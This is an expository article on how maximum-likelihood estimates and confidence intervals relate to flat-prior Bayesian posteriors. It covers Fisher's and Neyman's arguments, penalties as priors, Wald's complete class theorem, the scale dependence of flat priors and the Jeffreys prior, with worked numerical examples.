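# Maximum likelihood, flat priors and the meaning of confidence intervals

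## What do the estimates and intervals claim?

Statistical estimation uses data affected by chance to work out an unknown quantity, such as the average height of a population or the effect of a drug. Statisticians call this quantity a parameter and write it as θ. Frequentists treat θ as a fixed number and judge a method by how often it would give a right answer over many uses. Bayesians describe their uncertainty about θ with a probability distribution and revise it when data arrive. A frequentist typically reports a maximum-likelihood estimate and a confidence interval, while a Bayesian typically reports a posterior distribution and a credible interval.

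Bayesian and frequentist methods give the same numbers in some of the most common problems. If a Bayesian starts with a flat prior, which treats every value of θ alike, the posterior distribution peaks at the maximum-likelihood estimate, and its middle 95% often has the same endpoints as the frequentist 95% confidence interval. Statisticians have argued for about a century over what this match means.

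Suppose a researcher takes 25 readings of an unknown quantity θ. The readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean θ and a standard deviation of 5, which the researcher knows from long experience with the instrument. Their average is 2, which is the estimate of θ. Averages of 25 such readings are also normally distributed around θ, but with a smaller standard deviation of 5/√25 = 1, called the standard error.

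### Likelihood, prior and posterior

For any given θ, the probability density of an estimate x is

f(x | θ) = (1/√(2π)) · exp(−(x − θ)²/2).

With θ fixed, this formula describes which estimates are likely. Once the researcher has an estimate, x = 2, they can put it into the formula and let θ vary, which gives the likelihood. The likelihood is 0.399 at θ = 2, 0.242 at θ = 1 and 0.054 at θ = 0, so the density of the observed data is about 7.4 times as high under θ = 2 as under θ = 0. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of θ that maximizes the likelihood, here 2.

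These definitions go back to the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) insisted that a likelihood is not a probability. One can compare the likelihoods of two values of θ, but adding up the likelihoods of all the values between 0 and 1 does not give the probability that θ lies there. Fisher concluded that a sample alone cannot supply such a probability.

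Getting one takes a further ingredient, the prior: a probability distribution for θ that leaves the new data out of account. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that its total is 1. This gives the posterior, the distribution for θ once the data are in:

p(θ | x) = f(x | θ) · p(θ) / ∫ f(x | t) · p(t) dt.

The value of θ at which the posterior density is highest is the posterior mode, also called the MAP estimate (for "maximum a posteriori").

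A flat prior has the same density at every value of θ. Multiplying the likelihood by a constant does not move its peak, so under a flat prior the posterior mode equals the maximum-likelihood estimate. Fisher called this resemblance "quite superficial", because re-expressing θ on another scale can move the posterior mode but never affects the maximum of the likelihood.

A flat prior poses no mathematical problem when θ has a limited range. The French mathematician Laplace, studying the proportion of births that were female, spread his prior evenly between 0 and 1, so its total was 1, as a probability distribution requires. In the example, θ could be any real number, and a constant density over the whole real line has an infinite total however small the constant. Statisticians call such a prior improper because it is not a probability distribution in the ordinary sense. *The Jeffreys Prior*,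 a set of Duke University course notes, gives the usual rule that an improper prior is acceptable if the posterior has a finite total for every possible observation, as it does in the example.

Anyone uneasy about infinite totals can instead consider an ordinary normal prior centred on 0. With a standard deviation of 1, this prior pulls the estimate halfway towards 0, and the middle 95% of the posterior runs from −0.39 to 2.39. With a standard deviation of 10, the interval runs from 0.03 to 3.93. As the prior gets wider still, the endpoints approach those given by the flat prior. In practice, then, "flat" can mean "very wide compared with the standard error".

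A wide prior is still an assumption, and sometimes an odd one. A commenter on the blog post *How to interpret confidence intervals?* (2017) brought up a well-known estimate that a programme for young children raised their adult earnings by 42%, with a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 82%. Anyone who reads that interval as a flat-prior posterior must accept a 50% chance that the true effect is larger than 42%, and few people who know the field would put the chance that high.

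### Two routes to 0.04 and 3.96

The frequentist derivation starts before there are any data. Write X for the estimate that the study will produce. Whatever θ is, 95% of the area under a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so

P(θ − 1.96 ≤ X ≤ θ + 1.96) = 0.95.

If X is within 1.96 of θ, then θ is within 1.96 of X. The same event therefore has a second description:

P(X − 1.96 ≤ θ ≤ X + 1.96) = 0.95.

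This yields the rule that the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. For an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1, the rule gives the interval from 0.04 to 3.96.

The Bayesian derivation starts from the observed 2. The flat prior's constant c appears in both the top and the bottom of Bayes' theorem and cancels. The posterior for θ is therefore proportional to exp(−(θ − 2)²/2), which is a normal curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability in each tail leaves the 95% credible interval, from 0.04 to 3.96.

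The agreement is exact because the formula depends on x and θ only through the distance between them, and treats that distance the same in either direction. A normal curve for the estimate, centred on θ, therefore becomes a normal curve for θ, centred on the estimate. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki call the two calculations a "perfect mirror image". The two sides agree on any type of interval, as long as both choose the same one. For example, a frequentist and a flat-prior Bayesian who wanted only an upper limit would both report 3.64. *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis* (Bayarri and Berger, 2004) describes the normal linear model, which includes this example, as the prototype of such exact agreement. Some other models share it.

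In the frequentist's 95%, θ is fixed and the samples vary. Suppose θ is 1. A study with an estimate of 2 has an interval of 0.04 to 3.96, which contains 1. Another study of the same quantity might have an estimate of 3.2 and an interval of 1.24 to 5.16, which does not. Over many such studies, 95% of the intervals contain the true θ, whatever its value. This percentage is called the coverage of the rule that produces the intervals.

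In the Bayesian's 95%, the data are fixed at 2 and θ varies. Fisher, who rejected the method, described what the calculation would mean in terms of frequencies. In his picture, a great many laboratories each study a different quantity, and the true values are spread evenly over a very wide range. If we keep only the laboratories whose estimate was 2, or very close to it, 95% of them are studying a quantity that lies between 0.04 and 3.96.

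Now change the picture, so that the true values cluster around 0 in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The frequentist's rule still covers the truth in 95% of all the laboratories, because it does so for each value of θ separately. Sorting the laboratories by their estimates gives other figures:

| Estimate | Interval from the rule | Share of these laboratories in which it contains θ |
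|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.96 to 1.96 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.04 to 3.96 | 91% |
| 4 | 2.04 to 5.96 | 48% |

A 95% confidence level is an average over all the estimates that might have occurred, so it is compatible with every row of this table. A credible level applies to one row at a time, and its accuracy depends on the prior. The flat prior would give a credible level of 95% in each of the three rows, and for these laboratories all three would be wrong.

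### Neyman's three steps

The standard definition of the confidence interval comes from Jerzy Neyman. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman (1937) began with researchers' existing practice of attaching a "plus or minus" to nearly every estimate they published. They evidently meant that the true value would frequently lie within that range, and Neyman wanted to give this practice an exact meaning using only probability theory.

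Bayes' theorem was no help to him in most cases. For Neyman a probability was a proportion within a defined set of possibilities, something a long series of experiments could approximate. A parameter is normally one fixed number. His comparison was with the thousandth decimal of π, which he did not know but which no experiment could make come out differently. Such a number has no prior distribution in his sense, and where a parameter does vary its distribution is seldom available. Putting in a constant for the missing prior did not solve this, because the output need not match any actual frequency. He did grant that the constant was legitimate under other theories of probability, such as that of the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, and compared the choice between theories to the choice between Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry. (Jeffreys was also the Fellow of the Royal Society who communicated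 Neyman's paper.)

So Neyman put the probability into the limits. Before the data come in, the lower limit L(X) and the upper limit U(X) are random, because they depend on a random sample. He required that

P(L(X) ≤ θ ≤ U(X) | θ) = 0.95

whatever the true value of θ, and whatever the values of any other unknowns in the model. (His own illustration used 0.99, and modern definitions usually ask for at least the stated level.) Given limits of this kind, the statistician takes three steps:

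1. Perform the experiment and record the data.
2. Calculate the two limits from the data by the rule.
3. State that θ lies between them.

The third step is an assertion, without a "probably", and is either true or false. The justification is that someone who always works this way will make true assertions about 95% of the time, provided the assumed model is correct.

Neyman also showed how to find such limits when no simple rearrangement will produce them. His method assigns to each possible θ a set of samples that has a 95% chance of occurring if that θ is the true one. The interval consists of every θ whose set includes the observed sample. In the example, if θ were 0, 95% of estimates would fall between −1.96 and 1.96. The observed estimate, 2, is outside that range, so the interval excludes 0. If θ were 0.5, the range would be −1.46 to 2.46, which includes 2, so the interval includes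 0.5. Checking every value this way gives 0.04 to 3.96 again.

Neyman pointed out that a statistician who worked on a thousand problems, each with its own parameter and model, would be right in about 95% of them if every rule had 95% coverage. Bayarri and Berger regard this as the version of the frequentist principle that matters in real work. Textbooks tend to explain 95% coverage by imagining one experiment repeated endlessly, which hardly anyone does. According to Bayarri and Berger, the textbook version survives because it is mathematically convenient, since a rule with 95% coverage at each fixed θ must also have 95% coverage over any series of different θs.

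The 95% is a property of the rule that produces the interval, which the word "interval" tends to hide. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, therefore use two terms. A confidence procedure is the rule that turns data into limits, here "the estimate plus or minus 1.96", and its output is random until the data arrive. A confidence interval is what the procedure gives for the data in hand, here the fixed numbers 0.04 and 3.96. A researcher who writes "95% confidence interval: 0.04 to 3.96" is strictly reporting those two numbers and how often the procedure produces intervals that contain the true value.

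Neyman compared interval estimation to roulette in a casino, with the unknown θ corresponding to the gamblers' bets and a correct assertion about θ to a win for the bank. The bank knows how often it will win in the long run, whatever the gamblers bet on. But seeing the ball stop at number 1 does not help the bank guess what they bet on. On this view, a computed interval has no probability of containing θ other than the trivial 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.

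Most people who see "0.04 to 3.96, 95%" in a paper want to know how sure they can be that θ is in that interval. In this example, a Bayesian with a flat prior can answer that θ is between 0.04 and 3.96 with probability 0.95. Kass (2011), in *Statistical Inference*, compares the frequentist and Bayesian readings of an interval for a mean, using 49 observations with a known standard deviation of 1 and an average of 10.2. The interval is 10.2 plus or minus 2/7. A frequentist may say that 95% of intervals made this way, from infinitely many samples, would cover the mean. A Bayesian with a sufficiently wide prior may say that the mean is in this interval with probability 0.95.

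This leads to two disputes. The first is whether the matching numbers also mean the same thing, so that the frequentist has been using a flat prior without admitting it, or whether two different calculations happen to agree when the model is symmetrical enough. The second is what anyone may say about an interval once it has been computed, here as 0.04 to 3.96, and the other samples that might have occurred are no longer being considered.

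## When is a maximum-likelihood estimate a posterior mode?

The claim that frequentists use a hidden flat prior starts from some algebra about point estimates. Taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes' theorem into a sum:

log p(θ | x) = log f(x | θ) + log p(θ) − log m(x).

Here m(x), the denominator in Bayes' theorem, is an integral over all values of θ, so for given data it doesn't depend on θ. If the prior is flat, log p(θ) is constant too, so the log posterior and the log likelihood peak at the same θ. This doesn't require a normal curve, a large sample or a symmetrical model, and it also holds for several parameters.

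KIPAC's *Frequentism*, a set of course notes for astrophysicists, describes maximum likelihood as "essentially Bayes under another name". But the algebra applies only to the peak of the posterior, which can be an odd thing to report.

Suppose 10 independent trials, each with the same unknown probability of success θ, produce 7 successes. The likelihood is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Its logarithm, 7 log θ + 3 log(1 − θ), has slope 7/θ − 3/(1 − θ), which is zero at the maximum-likelihood estimate, θ = 0.70. With a prior spread evenly between 0 and 1, the posterior is the same curve rescaled to an area of 1, so its mode is also 0.70. But the posterior mean is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.667.

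The gap matters more if all 10 trials fail. The likelihood is then (1 − θ)¹⁰, which is highest at θ = 0, so the maximum-likelihood estimate and the posterior mode are both 0. A value of 0 would mean that success is impossible, but the posterior as a whole does not support that conclusion. Its mean is 1/12, or about 0.083, half of its probability lies above 0.061, and only about 10% lies below 0.01.

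A Bayesian who must report a single number can choose the one that minimises the expected loss. This is the posterior mean if the loss is squared error, and the median if it is absolute error. The mode is the best choice only if all errors are equally bad, whatever their size (strictly, it is the limit of the best estimates when errors below a shrinking tolerance are ignored). Reading a maximum-likelihood estimate as a Bayesian one therefore requires choosing both a flat prior and the mode. Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*, objected to both choices. He wrote that if the posterior for a single parameter had any objective reality, we would surely have preferred its mean or median.

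### How far does another prior move the mode?

For most other priors the match is approximate, and a short calculation gives the size of the error. Write ℓ(θ) for the log likelihood, g(θ) for the log prior, θ̂ for the maximum-likelihood estimate and θ* for the posterior mode. At the posterior mode the two slopes cancel:

ℓ′(θ*) + g′(θ*) = 0.

The slope of the log likelihood is zero at θ̂. Close to θ̂ it changes at a nearly constant rate, so ℓ′(θ*) ≈ −J(θ* − θ̂), where J = −ℓ″(θ̂) measures how sharply the log likelihood curves at its peak. If the prior changes little over that distance, g′(θ*) is close to g′(θ̂), and

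θ* − θ̂ ≈ g′(θ̂)/J.

With n independent observations, the log likelihood is a sum of n terms, so J grows in proportion to n. The prior doesn't change as data accumulate, so the shift shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The standard error is about 1/√J, so it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A large enough sample therefore makes the shift small even compared with the standard error.

A prior proportional to θ(1 − θ) peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. With this prior, the posterior mode after x successes in n trials is (x + 1)/(n + 2). The following figures assume that 70% of the trials succeed.

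| Trials | Posterior mode | Shift from 0.70 | Standard error | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6667 | −0.0333 | 0.145 | −0.23 |
| 100 | 0.6961 | −0.0039 | 0.046 | −0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.6996 | −0.0004 | 0.014 | −0.03 |

The 0.667 in the first row is also the flat-prior posterior mean from the same data, because both equal (x + 1)/(n + 2). So an estimate alone doesn't identify the prior. A Bayesian could arrive at 0.667 by reporting the mean under a flat prior or the mode under a humped one.

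The formula also shows that a prior that isn't flat everywhere can still leave a particular estimate unchanged, provided its slope is zero at θ̂ and it doesn't create a higher peak elsewhere. In the earlier example with the 25 readings, a normal prior centred on 2 would have left the estimate of 2 unchanged but moved any other estimate. Only a flat prior matches the maximum-likelihood estimate wherever it falls.

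O'Reilly's *Approximations based on the likelihood*, an extract from a Bayesian textbook, states that the posterior mode is "very close" to the maximum of the likelihood when the likelihood dominates the prior. That condition can fail even in a large sample. If the prior rules out values of θ above 0.6, the mode cannot reach a maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.70, however many trials the researcher runs. The approximation also assumes that the likelihood levels off at its maximum, but after 10 failures in 10 trials the likelihood is still rising as θ falls to 0.

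Hartigan (1998), in *The Maximum Likelihood Prior*, studied the same question for Bayesians who minimise an expected loss instead of taking the mode. His loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimated distribution of the data is from the true one. He found that the estimate from any smooth prior differs from the maximum-likelihood estimate by order 1/n, although near a boundary the difference may be of order 1/√n, the same order as a standard error.

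Hartigan then looked for a prior that would bring the two closer still. For a success probability θ, this prior is flat in the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), rather than in θ. After 7 successes in 10 trials, it gives a posterior mean of exactly 0.70, the maximum-likelihood estimate. With more than one parameter, there is often no such prior. Hartigan showed that some other estimator then does better than maximum likelihood in large samples under Kullback–Leibler loss. In these models, the posterior mode under a flat prior still equals the maximum-likelihood estimate, but no prior would lead a Bayesian who uses Kullback–Leibler loss to maximum likelihood, even to this degree of approximation.

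### Penalties as priors

Statisticians often maximise a log likelihood plus a penalty, which is some other function of the parameters. The log posterior is the log likelihood plus the log prior, up to an additive constant, so the result is a posterior mode whenever the penalty is the logarithm of a prior, even if the statistician did not intend it as one.

Ridge regression is a standard example. A regression predicts an outcome from several variables, each multiplied by a coefficient βⱼ. If the errors are normal with variance σ², maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors, S(β). Ridge regression minimises

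S(β) + λ Σ βⱼ²

instead, which makes the coefficients smaller and usually less sensitive to noise. Now give each coefficient an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ². Apart from constants, the negative log posterior is S(β)/(2σ²) + Σ βⱼ²/(2τ²). Multiplying by 2σ² gives the ridge formula with λ = σ²/τ². Setting λ to 0 corresponds to an infinitely wide prior and gives back ordinary least squares. For a single coefficient with an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 1, a prior standard deviation of 1 means λ = 1 and a ridge estimate of 1. This is the same halfway pull that the normal prior produced in the example of the 25 readings.

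The lasso replaces the squares in the penalty with absolute values, λ Σ |βⱼ|. The matching prior is the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|β|/b), and λ is 2σ²/b. This density has a sharp point at 0, where the slope of its logarithm jumps from 1/b to −1/b. If the slope of the log-likelihood at 0 is smaller than 1/b in absolute value, the posterior mode is exactly 0. With b = 1 and a standard error of 1, the lasso turns an estimate of 2 into 1 and an estimate of 0.8 into 0, while the ridge penalty above turns 0.8 into 0.4.

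Users value the lasso's zero estimates because they remove variables from the model. But the Laplace prior and the posterior both give zero probability to β = 0, and a Bayesian who reported the posterior mean would almost never report a zero. This is one reason to doubt that the penalty expresses anyone's beliefs.

Maximum-likelihood estimates are often biased, meaning that their average over repeated samples differs from θ, typically by an amount of order 1/n. In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed a change to the likelihood equations that removes this leading part of the bias. In a broad class of models, including logistic regression, this frequentist correction is equivalent to adding the logarithm of the Jeffreys prior to the log likelihood. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, the average curvature of the log likelihood.

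Firth's estimate of the log-odds of success corresponds to a success probability of (x + ½)/(n + 1) after x successes in n trials. This probability is 0.682 after 7 successes in 10 and 0.045 after 0 in 10. With 0 successes, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the log-odds is minus infinity, while Firth's is about −3.04. The calculation is the same whether a researcher justifies Firth's estimate by its small bias over repeated samples or by the Jeffreys prior.

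### From Laplace's causes to Fisher's likelihood

The link between maximum likelihood and flat priors is older than the term "maximum likelihood". Thomas Bayes worked out the posterior for a success probability by assuming that ranges of equal width were equally frequent. In a note, he suggested that this assumption was reasonable for someone who knew nothing beyond the sample. Fisher thought that Bayes had doubted the idea, since he never published it. Bayes's friend Richard Price had it published after Bayes died.

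Laplace was less hesitant, and in his 1774 memoir on the probability of causes he took the possible causes of an event to be equally probable before the event (Gill, 2021, *Laplace’s “Memoire sur la Probabilite des Causes par le Evenemens.” (1774)*). In *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, Stigler (1986) calls the memoir the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, the old name for inferring the probabilities of causes from observations.

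Laplace used the posterior median as his estimate. According to Stigler (2007), in *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood*, Daniel Bernoulli came closer to the modern method in 1778, when he multiplied the densities of the observations together and looked for the value that made the product largest. He gave little reason for doing so. In 1809 Gauss supplied one by combining an explicit uniform prior with the posterior mode. If the errors in the observations yᵢ are normal, the posterior for θ is proportional to

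exp(−Σ(yᵢ − θ)²/(2σ²)),

so the most probable θ is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. This was Gauss's derivation of the method of least squares. He later treated the precision of the observations in the same way. In *Gauss on Precision of Observations*, an English translation of that work, he takes the probabilities of two possible values of the precision to be in the same ratio as the probabilities of the data under each, and then finds the maximum.

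Nineteenth-century textbooks repeated the calculation but often left out the prior. Aldrich (1997), in *R. A. Fisher and the Making of Maximum Likelihood 1912–1922*, found this omission in the textbook based on the lectures of Fisher's tutor. Students learned that the most probable values of the unknowns were those that made the data most probable, without learning that this depends on an assumption about the prior.

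Fisher wrote his first paper on the subject in 1912, while still an undergraduate. Edwards (1997) reprints it in full in *Three Early Papers on Efficient Parametric Estimation*. Fisher proposed an "absolute criterion" for fitting curves, which was to choose the parameters that maximize P, the product of the chances of the observations. He called the result "the most probable set of values". But he insisted that P was "a relative probability only", which could be used to compare one point with another but could not be added up over a region.

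This restriction affected the paper's example of estimating the mean and variance of a normal curve together. Maximising P over both gives a variance estimate equal to the sum of squared deviations from the average, divided by n. A lecturer named T. L. Bennett had integrated P over all possible means and then maximised the result, which gives n − 1 in place of n. Bayesians routinely integrate over an unknown of no direct interest, but Fisher called it illegitimate. So even at this stage he was using the peak of a flat-prior posterior while refusing to treat the rest of it as a distribution.

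In 1916 Fisher told the statistician Karl Pearson that his own criterion came from "the Principle of Inverse Probability". The next year Pearson and his collaborators published a study of the correlation coefficient. They wrote that Fisher's estimate assumed all values of the correlation to be equally likely beforehand, and objected that no experience supported this assumption. Aldrich considers their reading of Fisher reasonable. Fisher was furious, and in 1921 he denied having assumed any prior and gave "likelihood" its technical meaning to distinguish it from probability. A year later, he admitted that he "must indeed plead guilty" to having based his original argument on inverse probability.

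Historians have tried to explain how Fisher could say both things within a few months. Edwards (1997), in *What Did Fisher Mean by “Inverse Probability” in 1912–1922?*, suggests that Fisher distinguished inverse probability, which for him only compared parameter values two at a time, from a Bayesian analysis with a full distribution for the parameter. On this reading, calling the young Fisher simply a Bayesian is misleading. Aldrich also finds that Fisher used the term in his own way, but largely accepts the guilty plea as stated.

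Fisher's later argument seems to favour Aldrich. In 1922 he examined the rule that the probabilities of two hypotheses are in the same ratio as the chances of the data under each. He concluded that it amounts to assuming that our universe came from a population in which each hypothesis is true half the time, which is a flat prior over the two hypotheses. If the 1912 paper relied on this rule, as Fisher said it did, it relied on a flat prior, whether or not he realised it at the time.

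By 1922 Fisher had a different justification for maximum likelihood, based on how estimates behave over repeated samples. One measure was efficiency, the share of the available information that an estimator uses in large samples. For normal data, an estimate of the standard deviation based on absolute deviations needs 14% more observations to be as accurate as one based on squared deviations. Fisher also introduced the sufficient statistic, a summary of the data to which no other statistic can add information about θ. He believed maximum likelihood would always lead to such a summary, although he said he was not satisfied with his proof. By 1925, as Stigler recounts, he had recognised that some problems have no sufficient statistic of the kind he wanted.

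Zabell (1989) argues in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability* that inverse methods, at least in modified forms, remained respectable until the 1920s, and that the work of Fisher and then Neyman pushed them aside for about 25 years. Fisher gave the impression that George Boole, John Venn and George Chrystal had already discredited the theory in the nineteenth century and that he was finishing it off.

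In 1930 Fisher described the connection between maximum likelihood and inverse probability as a "historical accident" that went back to Gauss. He argued that the flat prior and the mode were both arbitrary, and that their errors cancelled when the scale of θ changed. (In the same paper he proposed his "fiducial" method of getting probabilities for θ without a prior.) Although maximum likelihood began as a flat-prior calculation, this history doesn't show that it still needs a flat prior, because the arguments from efficiency and sufficiency don't use one.

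### Estimators outside the identity

Frequentists also use many estimators that do not maximise a likelihood. The method of moments, which Pearson promoted, chooses the parameters so that the model's mean, variance and so on equal those of the sample. The sample median is the middle observation. An unbiased estimator is one whose average over repeated samples equals θ, whatever θ is. None of these definitions involves the likelihood, so the identity does not hold for these estimators in general.

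The sample average maximises the likelihood for normal data, and the median does so for data from a Laplace distribution. In other models, either can be far from the maximum-likelihood estimate. Fisher imagined drawing lines at random angles through a point one unit from a long straight line, and recording where they cross it. The crossings follow a Cauchy distribution, and the problem is to find its centre. The average is useless here, because the average of 100 crossings has the same distribution as a single crossing. The median works well, with a standard error of about 1.57/√n in large samples, but maximum likelihood does better, at about 1.41/√n.

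Fisher also compared the method of moments with maximum likelihood for a family of skewed curves now known as gamma distributions. When all three parameters were unknown, the moment estimate of the curve's shape could have an efficiency of 27%, or below 3% for more skewed curves. At 27%, a researcher using moments needs nearly four times as many observations to match the accuracy of maximum likelihood. A Bayesian who wants the posterior mode under a flat prior would have no reason to use the moment estimate.

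Unbiased estimators conflict with Bayesian ones in a more general way. Suppose that the prior is proper and has a finite variance, and that an estimator T is both unbiased and equal to the posterior mean, which is the Bayesian choice under squared error. In symbols, E(T | θ) = θ and E(θ | X) = T. Now average the product θT over both the prior and the data. Taking the data as given first,

E(θT) = E(T · E(θ | X)) = E(T²).

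Taking θ as given first,

E(θT) = E(θ · E(T | θ)) = E(θ²).

The expected squared error is therefore

E((T − θ)²) = E(T²) − 2E(θT) + E(θ²) = 0.

So T would have to equal θ with probability 1. This can happen, for example, if someone knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails and estimates its chance of heads from a single toss. In ordinary problems, where the data leave some uncertainty, no estimator can be both.

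This is because a proper prior pulls estimates towards the values it weights most heavily. With the normal prior that halves every estimate in the example of the 25 readings, the posterior mean averages 1 over repeated samples if θ is 2. The proof does not apply to a flat prior on the whole real line, because that prior is improper and E(θ²) is infinite. Its posterior mean is the sample average, which is unbiased.

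The proof also applies only to posterior means. Under a flat prior between 0 and 1, which is proper, the posterior mode is the observed proportion of successes, x/n, and it is unbiased. The posterior mean, (x + 1)/(n + 2), is biased. With 10 trials and a true success probability of 0.70, it averages 0.667.

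## Does the match make the frequentist estimate a Bayesian one?

Suppose two researchers have each seen 7 successes in 10 trials. One reports 0.70 as the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, and the other reports it as the most probable value of θ under a flat prior. If their numbers would match whatever the data, and they would use them in the same way, it is hard to point to a practical difference between the two researchers. The first may deny having a prior, but acts exactly as someone with a flat prior would. Many Bayesians define a person's probabilities by the choices the person would make, so they would say the first researcher has a flat prior.

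A theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald seems to extend this argument from maximum likelihood to almost every sensible method.

### Wald's complete class theorem

A loss L(θ, d) is the cost of reporting d when the true value is θ. The risk of a rule δ is its average loss over repeated samples, with θ held fixed:

R(θ, δ) = E[L(θ, δ(X)) | θ].

Shaw (2019), in the Bath lectures *Statistical Inference*, calls a rule inadmissible if another rule's risk is never higher and is lower for at least one θ. Otherwise the rule is admissible. A Bayes rule minimises the risk averaged over some prior.

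If θ has finitely many possible values and the losses are finite, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. Conversely, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every value of θ positive probability. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, note that simple geometry is enough to prove the first result.

Take a parameter with two possible values, θ₁ and θ₂. Each rule then has two risks, which we can plot as a point on a graph. Tossing a coin, possibly a biased one, to decide between two rules gives any point on the straight line between them, so the points fill a region without dents. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of the region, because otherwise another rule would have a lower risk on one axis and no higher risk on the other. Since there are no dents, we can draw a straight line through that point with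 the whole region on or above it. The line has the equation

w₁R(θ₁, δ) + w₂R(θ₂, δ) = constant,

and no rule gives a smaller total. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights w₁ and w₂ are the prior.

For example, suppose a researcher knows that θ is either 0.5 or 0.8 and must choose between them after 10 trials. Both mistakes are equally bad. The researcher chooses 0.8 if there are at least 7 successes. The likelihood of 0.8 is 1.72 times that of 0.5 after 7 successes, but only 0.43 times after 6. A Bayesian would therefore use the same cutoff if their prior probability for 0.8 was between 0.37 and 0.70. A cutoff of 8 would correspond to a prior probability between 0.13 and 0.37.

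The cutoff depends on the losses as much as on the prior. If the loss from wrongly choosing 0.8 were twice the loss from wrongly choosing 0.5, the cutoff of 7 would correspond to a prior probability between 0.54 and 0.82. So we can infer a prior from someone's choices only if we know their losses.

The theorem needs more conditions when a parameter has infinitely many possible values, as most do. Shaw tells students that the general version "holds for practical purposes", but the extra conditions matter for flat priors in particular. If the possible values form a closed and bounded set, such as the range from 0 to 1, and the risks are continuous in θ, then every admissible rule is still a Bayes rule. On an unbounded range, an admissible rule may not be a Bayes rule. Under some regularity conditions, admissible rules are limits of Bayes rules, and under stricter ones they are "generalised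 Bayes", meaning they come from applying Bayes' theorem to an improper prior.

The sample average in the example of the 25 readings shows why the theorem needs these extensions. Because it is unbiased, it can't be the posterior mean under a proper prior with finite variance, but the posterior means under wide normal priors come close to it. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the lowest possible average squared error is 0.99, and the sample average's is 1. The sample average is therefore a limit of Bayes rules, and it is generalised Bayes under the flat prior.

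Duanmu and Roy point out that improper priors cause problems, including paradoxes in which different ways of doing the same calculation disagree. They avoid ordinary improper priors by using a number system with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers, in which a uniform prior can cover the whole real line and still have a total probability of 1. They call a rule "extended admissible" if no rival beats it at every θ by some fixed margin. They prove that a rule is extended admissible exactly when its average risk, under some prior of the new kind, is within an infinitesimal of the best possible. Their result needs no regularity conditions, so a defender of the hidden prior can make the claim very general.

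Even so, it covers only rules that pass some test of admissibility, and maximum likelihood doesn't always pass. Hartigan showed that maximum likelihood is inadmissible in large samples for estimating a success probability under Kullback–Leibler loss. With three or more unknown means, it is inadmissible even under squared error, so a limit of Bayes rules isn't always a good rule.

### Flat on which scale?

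Suppose the researcher with 7 successes in 10 trials works with the log-odds, φ = log(θ/(1 − θ)). A success probability of 0.70 corresponds to a log-odds of 0.847. This is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of φ, because each φ has the same likelihood as the corresponding θ.

A probability density behaves differently, because it is an amount of probability per unit of the scale. The probability in a small interval must be the same whichever scale we use:

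p(φ) · Δφ = p(θ) · Δθ.

As the intervals shrink, this becomes

p(φ) = p(θ) · |dθ/dφ|.

The factor |dθ/dφ| is called the Jacobian. Here θ = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)), and differentiating gives dθ/dφ = θ(1 − θ). An interval of length 0.1 on the log-odds scale therefore covers about 0.025 of θ near θ = 0.5, but only about 0.009 near θ = 0.9. A prior that is flat in θ puts less probability in the interval near 0.9, so its density on the log-odds scale peaks at φ = 0, where θ = 0.5.

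With a flat prior on θ, the posterior density for θ is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³ and peaks at 0.70. The density for φ is proportional to

θ⁷(1 − θ)³ · θ(1 − θ) = θ⁸(1 − θ)⁴,

which peaks where θ = 8/12, or 0.667. To get 0.70 on the log-odds scale, the Bayesian needs a prior that is flat in φ. On the θ scale, that prior is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and its posterior mode is 0.75.

This is a serious problem for the hidden-prior claim. Converting a maximum-likelihood estimate to another scale doesn't change it in substance, but each scale needs a different flat prior to match it. This dependence on scale is also a problem for anyone who defends the flat prior as a description of ignorance. A flat prior on θ makes θ equally likely to be above or below 0.5, so the chance of two successes in a row, θ², is equally likely to be above or below 0.25, which means the prior on θ² is not flat. Someone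 who knows nothing about θ knows nothing about θ² either, so it is unclear why they should spread their belief evenly over one and not the other.

The posterior is consistent across scales. With a flat prior on θ, the probability that θ is above 0.5 is 0.887, and so is the probability that φ is above 0. The median of θ is 0.676, which converts exactly to the median of φ. Results can differ between scales because a prior that is flat on one is generally not flat on the other, and because the mode on one need not convert to the mode on the other.

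Harold Jeffreys's rule for choosing a prior, which also lies behind Firth's correction, gives the same answer on every scale. The prior is proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information. This also equals the average squared slope of the log likelihood, and changing the scale multiplies each slope by dθ/dφ. Hence

√I(φ) = √I(θ) · |dθ/dφ|,

which is how a density must change. Two people who apply the rule on different scales end up with the same prior.

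For a success probability θ, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). It is higher near 0 and 1, where estimates of θ are more precise. With 100 trials, the standard error is 0.05 if θ is 0.5 and 0.03 if θ is 0.9. The prior gives the range within one standard error of each value the same probability, about 6.4%. In general, the Jeffreys prior gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints the experiment can distinguish equally well. In the example of the 25 readings, the precision is the same for every θ, so the Jeffreys prior is flat.

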